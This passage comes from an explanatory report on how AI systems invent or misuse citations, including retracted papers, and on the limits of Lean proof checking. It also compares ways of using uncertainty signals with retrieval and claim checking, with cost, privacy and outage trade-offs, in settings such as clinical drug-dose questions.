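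Expert review catches few of these references. Each NeurIPS paper had passed three to five reviewers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of invented references in submissions to arXiv, a large preprint server, got past its moderators. They also tracked preprints from another server that were later published in journals, and found that 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

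Database checks can also miss false citations. Nine of the 13 invented citations in İlter's study mixed details of real papers with false ones. One gave the correct identifier for a real paper, *Self-Refine*, but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. Software that checked only the identifier would have accepted it. An automatic comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine.

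Invented references also contaminate the databases. Once several authors have copied one, Google Scholar may list it as a work that other papers cite. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if they found consistent evidence that several papers cited it, so their method could count a widely copied invention as real.

None of these audits tests whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it. Zhao and colleagues consider citing a real paper for a claim it doesn't support more common than citing an invented paper, and much harder to detect.

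### Papers that journals have retracted

A reference can be accurate but unreliable as evidence because the journal has retracted the paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without internet access about 161 prominent retracted papers. The models wrongly classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. They rarely made the opposite error, with only 28 false claims of retraction about 34,070 other papers when given the title and abstract.

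Access to the literature often does not solve this problem. In mid-2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free assistants on 15 retracted papers (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026). They asked each assistant for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, giving five correct responses for 8 of the 15 papers. Three assistants built for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did so for none. SciSpace also included the retracted paper without a warning when asked about 8 of the 15 topics. The marking was strict, and an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" counted as wrong. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools may rely on rarely updated databases.

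In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave three models the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked which study each one came from. ChatGPT-4o used retracted papers in 74 answers and mentioned the retraction in fewer than two-thirds of them. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, but it invented references in 82 answers.

The passages that a search returns from a retracted paper may not mention the retraction, and a collection may hold a copy from before the paper was retracted. Searching for more passages on the same topic won't reliably reveal a retraction, but an ordinary program can check each paper against a register such as the Retraction Watch database before the model uses the paper.

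### Claims that a program can check

Looking up a paper in a retraction register gives stronger support than a citation because the result doesn't depend on how anyone reads a passage. The program applies a fixed rule, and an auditor can run it again. But the lookup shows only whether the register lists a retraction, and the register may be incomplete. A calculation likewise shows only that a result follows from its inputs, which may be wrong. A formal proof gives the strongest support because it shows that a theorem follows from stated axioms in every case the theorem covers.

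Lean is a programming language for formal proofs. A mathematician or a model writes both the statement and the proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel rejects the proof unless every step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier results. A model may write the proof entirely from latent knowledge, but if the kernel accepts it, the reader doesn't need to trust that knowledge or any confidence score.

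On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a model's proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, along with a Lean version. The hypothesis concerns a basic problem in logic, deciding whether a formula with n variables can be made true by setting each variable to true or false. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that, under the hypothesis, the problem takes exponential time in the worst case. In its standard form, the hypothesis is that even for simple formulas, no algorithm can beat a running time of 2 to the power δn, for some fixed δ above zero. OpenAI's algorithm is faster because its exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n.

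Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this point about the new result. If the statement had allowed a different algorithm for each input size n, it would have been trivially true, because an algorithm for a single size could store a table of all the answers. Lean would accept a proof of that statement, but the proof would not refute the hypothesis, which concerns a single algorithm that works for every size.

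A person has to read the Lean statement to check that it expresses the intended result. Szeider did this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it does, but with a weaker limit on the running time than the written proof gives. The weaker limit is still enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), but readers have to rely on the written proof for the stronger one.

The Lean check also does not show whether the algorithm is useful. Szeider calculated that the algorithm does no better than trying every choice unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Szeider published the script, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

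Another gap is that Lean accepts axioms without proof, and an author can add new ones. A public software package by Mintpath offers a "machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP". According to its description, the proof relies on two added axioms, both classical results with published proofs. Lean has checked only that the conclusion follows if those axioms are true, and P versus NP remains one of the most famous open problems in computer science. An auditor can have Lean list every axiom a theorem depends on.

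Despite these limits, specialists still give weight to a Lean check. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses another OpenAI proof, which settles a question that Yuen's 2016 theorem left open. Yuen presumed the proof was correct because a Lean version reportedly existed, but still needed time to understand the argument.

Most scientific claims can't be proved from axioms, so they have no equivalent of a proof checker. A program can confirm that the metformin label gives 1000 mg for an eGFR of 38, and it can recompute a trial's statistics from the recorded data. But it can't confirm that the patients took their tablets or that the result would hold in another hospital. Those claims need evidence from observation.

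### Questions that nobody has settled

At the frontier of research, neither the model's latent knowledge nor the literature has a settled answer. Both are likely to reflect the same prevailing opinion, so agreement between them adds little evidence. In September 2026, a search for the Exponential Time Hypothesis would have returned many papers that assumed it was true. A model could have answered "probably true" ten times out of ten and cited those papers accurately, and the hypothesis would still have been false.

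Prevailing opinion can also slow the search for an answer. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thinks people had probably made less progress because they believed the conjecture. A system that deferred to the literature would have started with the same belief. The model could still convince experts who had believed the conjecture, because they could check its proof.

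In biology, papers on an open question often contradict one another. A 2010 study linked high levels of the protein LEF1 in colorectal tumours to longer survival, and a study published the next year linked them to shorter survival. A system that retrieved only one of these studies could give an answer that was grounded in its source but omitted the disagreement.

Skarlinski and colleagues adapted PaperQA2 to look for claims in biology papers that other work appeared to contradict. It found an average of 2.34 such claims per paper across 93 papers. Experts who read its evidence agreed with 70% of a sample of these findings. When experts judged claims from the same passages without seeing the system's reasoning, they agreed with it only 60% of the time and with each other 76% of the time. Skarlinski and colleagues suspect that the system was overconfident. It was much better at recognizing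 when there was no evidence at all. When given 42 claims that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had reported on, it answered that evidence was lacking 98% of the time.

Internal signals are also hard to validate on open questions, because nobody can grade the answers until someone settles the question. A model that is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence on textbook questions may be right much less often at the same confidence on open ones, and its users might not find out for years.

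## Can internal signals and retrieval be combined?

A developer can combine internal signals and retrieval in three ways. The system can limit searches to questions where an internal signal shows doubt. It can search for every question and then measure how uncertain it is about the answer based on the retrieved sources. It can also write an answer first, check each claim against sources and send the claims that fail to a person. Retrieved passages can be irrelevant, incomplete or contradictory, so according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), retrieval is useful when it removes more uncertainty than it adds. This rule is sensible but hard to apply, because a system cannot observe either quantity before it searches.

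### Searching only when the model is unsure

In the simplest version, the model answers from latent knowledge, and software searches only if the answer's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) found that raising the threshold reduced searches and lowered accuracy only slightly. Some systems instead search when the subject is obscure, because models have less knowledge of obscure subjects. But associated errors are more common on well-known subjects, so these systems would miss many of them.

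A model can also be unsure for different reasons. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) gives two examples from English football. A model may have read almost nothing about the head coach of Forest Green Rovers, a small club. It has probably read a lot about Chelsea's head coach, but several people have held that job in recent years, so its training text supports several answers.

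Dey and colleagues propose two probes that read the model's activations in a single pass over the question. One would predict how often the fact appears in the training text. The other would predict the entropy of the fact's competing versions, calculated from each version's share of the appearances with the same formula as semantic entropy. The system would search when the fact is rare and reason for longer when the entropy is high.

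They have not yet tested these probes. Their preliminary experiment used semantic entropy and another entropy measure to trigger searches for Llama 2 7B, a small, old model. The two triggers beat searching for every question by 3.3% and 2.1%. Longer reasoning also may not resolve competing versions of a rule, because the current version may date from after the model's training. In medicine and law, competing versions are a good reason to search.

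Another option is to train the model to express its uncertainty. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* trained one model to state its confidence and another to mark uncertainty while reasoning, then used them to trigger searches on 2,500 factual questions.

| System | Questions that triggered a search | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, never searching | 0% | 25.9% |
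| Untrained model, always searching | 100% | 28.4% |
| DRAGIN, an earlier trigger based on token uncertainty and attention | 76.8% | 32.7% |
| Model trained to mark uncertainty | 61.4% | 40.9% |
| Model trained to state its confidence | 48.1% | 41.6% |

Searching on every question raised the untrained model's score from 23.4% to 34.0% on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, but lowered it from 54.8% to 43.0% on trivia. A good trigger could exploit this difference by searching only when it is likely to help. The experiment did not include a trained model that always searched, so some of the trained model's improvement may come from the training and not from choosing when to search.

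The training made errors much easier to catch. On a separate set of questions, the marker and a probe together triggered a search for 576 of the model's 653 wrong answers, compared with 128 of 848 before training. The remaining 77 wrong answers triggered no search, so retrieval could not correct them.

In *Know Before You Fetch*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) made a fairer comparison. They used the average token probability of a closed-book answer to decide whether a Qwen3 model should read zero, one or five passages. They compared this method with simple rules that allowed the same amount of reading but ignored confidence, such as retrieving passages for a random half of the questions.

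With a budget of half a passage per question, using confidence raised accuracy by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points in all seven tests. With a budget of one passage or more, it helped very little when each question came with its own small pool of passages, which usually contained the answer. Gains remained substantial (up to 5.1 points) only in some tests that searched 3.5 million Wikipedia passages, where the retrieved passages often turned a right answer into a wrong one.

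Confidence was also a better guide to whether to search than to how much to read. Among answers that a first passage changed, low confidence distinguished those it corrected from those it made wrong with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74. When the number of passages increased from one to five, the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.58, close to guessing.

### Measuring doubt after the search

A system that searches for every question can still use an internal signal to decide whether to show the result. This is difficult because adding text to the prompt changes the signal, whether or not the text helps.

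Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, tested seven signals on two older models with about 7 billion parameters. One signal estimates how many different meanings a model's ten sampled answers contain. For Mistral, on one set of questions, it averaged 4.18 without documents and 1.08 with the right document. With an irrelevant document it was also 1.08, although irrelevant documents did not improve accuracy. When retrieval turned one of Llama 2's right answers into a wrong one, the signal fell on average from 2.59 to 1.45, so the wrong answer looked more certain than the right answer it had replaced. (The study counted any reply that did not match the reference as wrong, so some of this agreement may come from models repeating that the document held no answer.)

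Soudani and colleagues then corrected the signals by checking whether the document supports the answer:

adjusted uncertainty = (1.2 − α) × uncertainty
α = 0.05a + 0.05b + 0.90s

Here a measures how well the answers with and without the document agree, b how well the document supports the answer given without it, and s how well it supports the answer given with it, each from 0 to 1. If the model gives the same answer both times and the document fully supports it, α is 1 and the uncertainty shrinks to a fifth. If the document doesn't support that answer at all, α is 0.05 and the uncertainty grows by 15%. With a small fact-checking model supplying the support scores, the correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.64–0.73 to 0.72–0.80 on three sets of questions. But it assumes that the document is true. With the old NHS page in the prompt, it would make "do not use metformin" look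 more certain.

The URAG benchmark, by Nguyen and colleagues, measures both accuracy and uncertainty. It turns eight datasets into multiple-choice questions and uses the conformal method to produce a set of options for each question, with a coverage target of 90%. A larger average set means more uncertainty. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with plain retrieval.

| Test | Accuracy, closed-book | Accuracy, retrieval | Options kept, closed-book | Options kept, retrieval |
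|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific claims | 45% | 70% | 2.59 | 1.94 |
| Health claims | 45% | 54% | 2.62 | 2.65 |
| Python code | 88% | 86% | 1.66 | 1.69 |
| Claims in conversation | 47% | 72% | 2.55 | 2.05 |
| Claims in conversation, with ten irrelevant documents added | 47% | 47% | 2.55 | 2.36 |

Accuracy and confidence rose together on scientific claims, but on health claims accuracy rose by nine points while uncertainty hardly changed. In the last row, the irrelevant documents erased the whole gain in accuracy, yet the model remained more confident than it had been without any documents. Part of that difference in confidence is technical, because the closed-book sets included the right option slightly more often than the others (93% against 90%).

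How a system combines its passages can also change its confidence. RAPTOR and REPLUG both scored 67% on a set of general four-option questions, but RAPTOR kept 2.32 options on average and REPLUG kept 3.72. REPLUG runs the model on each passage separately and averages the probabilities, which spreads them more evenly across the options. A hospital that replaced one system with the other would therefore need to set a new confidence threshold, even if accuracy stayed the same.

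Feeding the signal back to the model can also lower accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues put confidence scores in the prompt beside the retrieved passages, but swapped the score of the model's preferred option with a lower one. Accuracy fell from 40% with plain retrieval to 29% with the swapped scores on olympiad mathematics, and from 68% to 61% on the general questions.

Systems that search several times need a different method, because an early mistake can affect every later query. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2026) proposes one called R2C. The system answers the question normally, then answers it again, usually ten times, with one random disturbance each time. The disturbance may rephrase a search query, tell the model that what it has found so far is unhelpful, or have it check its final answer against the documents. The run then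 continues normally. Confidence is the share of these repeat runs that end with the original answer.

Across five systems and three sets of questions, R2C had an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.77 for the best alternative and 0.58 for semantic entropy. It probably does better because it tests the search as well as the model. Its runs found an average of 25 different documents per question, while restarting or resampling found about 16. It also matched the other methods' results with about three runs instead of ten. These tests all used a 7-billion-parameter model and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. If every run retrieves the same outdated page, all ten will give the same outdated answer.

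A test that takes less computation is to score a single answer with and without its evidence. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026), Binz, Soudani and Hasibi did this for questions about images. They recorded the token probabilities of the model's answer, then recalculated them without the image, without the retrieved text and without either. A small trained model combined the four sets of probabilities into one score, with an average AUROC of 0.88 on familiar kinds of data. Results were mixed when they applied this scorer to a different answering model, so it may need retraining when the answering model changes.

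### Checking a finished answer claim by claim

In claim checking, the search happens after the model answers. Software splits the answer into single claims and looks for sources on each. A checking model then classifies each claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned by the sources. Supported claims pass, and a person reviews the others. The check does not depend on the model's confidence, so it can catch a confident error that would never have triggered a search.

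The medical and legal checkers described earlier caught most errors, but most of the legal checker's warnings were false alarms. False alarms are a bigger problem in long answers. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of true claims, it will flag at least one claim in about a third of entirely correct 20-claim answers (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

The wording of the search also matters. A search for "metformin 2000 mg eGFR 38" is more likely to return pages that mention 2000 mg. A model's mistaken draft similarly led the Yale system to papers on the wrong childhood infection. It is safer to turn the claim back into a question, search for the maximum dose at an eGFR of 38, and compare the result with the model's answer. Even then, the check cannot catch anything the answer leaves out.

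### A thousand answers

A hypothetical example shows when it is better to search only in cases of doubt. A model gives 1,000 closed-book answers, 900 right and 100 wrong. Its internal signals indicate doubt about 150 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones, leaving 40 confident errors. Searching corrects 80% of wrong answers but makes a fraction c of right ones wrong.

Let c be the share of right answers that searching makes wrong. If the system searches only when the model has low confidence, it corrects 48 of the 60 low-confidence errors and makes 150c right answers wrong. The 40 high-confidence errors remain, so it ends with 52 + 150c errors. If it always searches, it corrects 80 of the 100 errors and makes 900c right answers wrong, ending with 20 + 900c errors. Always searching is better at c = 2%, with 38 errors against 55, but worse at c = 10%, with 110 against 67.

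Both systems search for the 210 low-confidence answers, so they differ only on the 790 high-confidence ones. Searching for those corrects 32 of the 40 errors (80%) but makes a fraction c of the 750 right answers wrong. Always searching therefore gives more right answers when c is below 32/750, or about 4.3%.

Measured values of c are often higher than that. On the health claims in URAG, plain retrieval spoiled 12% of the answers that Llama had right and repaired 27% of those it had wrong. At that repair rate, the break-even point in the example drops to 1.4%. In the seven tests by Dong and colleagues, reading five passages spoiled 7% to 36% of right answers and repaired 19% to 73% of wrong ones. These models were fairly small, though, and got 32% to 85% of the questions wrong. A model with more errors to repair can gain from searching on every question even if it loses a larger share of its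 right answers.

The calculation so far treats all errors as equally harmful. A confident closed-book error is probably worse than most, since the doctor sees a high score and has no source to open. Suppose it does five times as much harm as an error with a link. Searching only when the model's confidence is low then causes 5 × 40 + 12 + 150c = 212 + 150c units of harm, while always searching causes 20 + 900c. The break-even value of c rises from 4.3% to 25.6%. A hospital might then accept more errors in total to have fewer that nobody can detect.

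This argument depends on someone opening the links. If nobody does, an answer that retrieval has made wrong is as dangerous as any other confident error, particularly since retrieved text tends to raise confidence. The two kinds of error then count equally, so the break-even point returns to 4.3%.

If a claim checker run on the same thousand answers catches 90% of the wrong ones and wrongly flags 5% of the right ones, a person reviews 135 answers and can correct 90 errors, including 36 of the 40 confident ones. If that person instead reviewed every hesitant answer, they would have 210 to review and could correct only 60 errors, none of them confident. A checker that raised false alarms as often as the legal one would lose much of this advantage.

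### Cost, delay, privacy and breakdowns

The table applies the example's figures to each way of combining the approaches.

| | Search only when unsure | Always search, then score | Answer, then check claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches per 1,000 questions | 210 | 1,000 or more | At least one per claim |
| Delay | None added for confident answers, long for hesitant ones | One search for everybody, plus any repeated runs | All the checks, and sometimes a wait for a person |
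| What an outside search company receives | 210 questions | Every question | Every claim |
| Search service down | 790 answers continue, and the system should decline the rest | No grounded answers | Drafts but no checks |
| Nothing relevant in the collection | The system can decline | The model may fill the gap from memory | The claim goes to a person |

Fewer searches do not always make a system cheaper or faster, because the model usually has to write a closed-book answer before the software can measure its uncertainty. In one test by Dong and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model took 107 milliseconds to write that answer, while retrieving one Wikipedia passage and answering from it took 132. If the system searched for 21% of questions, as in the example, it would average 135 milliseconds per question, so the trigger would save no time. If each search retrieved five passages, which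 took 201 milliseconds, the trigger would save about a quarter of the time compared with searching for every question.

With reasoning models the waits become noticeable. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) reports 12.4 seconds and $0.018 per question without a search, and 15.8 seconds and $0.022 with Search-R1, which searches while it reasons. These prices cover only the text the model writes. A system that wrote a full closed-book answer first and started again with Search-R1 for 21% of questions would average 15.7 seconds and just under $0.023, saving practically nothing over using Search-R1 for every question. Users whose first answers were uncertain would wait 28 seconds. A probe applied to the question before the model answers, as Dey and colleagues propose, would avoid most of this extra time and expense if it worked. R2C would add to the expense, since even three extra runs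 would roughly quadruple the cost of an answer.

The privacy row matters most when the search runs on another company's servers, because a doctor's question may include a patient's age, diagnoses and test results. Searching only when the model is uncertain reduces the number of disclosures, but those questions may well concern unusual patients, who are easier to identify. Searching for a claim from the model's answer, such as "the maximum dose at an eGFR of 38 is 1000 mg", reveals less, provided that the answer does not repeat the patient's history. A hospital can avoid outside searches by keeping its own copy of the drug labels, but if the model runs on outside servers, the question has already left the hospital before any search begins.

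An outage is easy to handle if the software recognizes it, but dangerous if the failed search returns an empty list, which looks the same as a search that found nothing on the subject. The software should record whether a search failed or found nothing, and the answer should tell the doctor which happened. A system that normally searches should also warn users when it gives a closed-book answer, because they will otherwise assume that it has looked things up.

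Retrieval may lead to more unwarranted confidence when the passages hold part of an answer than when they hold none. In a small test with 30 questions, *I Don't Know* (2026) found that its systems expressed uncertainty in 234 of 240 answers when every passage was irrelevant. When the passages were relevant but incomplete, a plain retrieval system built on a GPT model still answered 19 of the 30 questions confidently. A version designed to reflect on its uncertainty answered only 6 confidently, but it also gave fewer confident answers when the passages were relevant, 12 compared with the plain system's 22.
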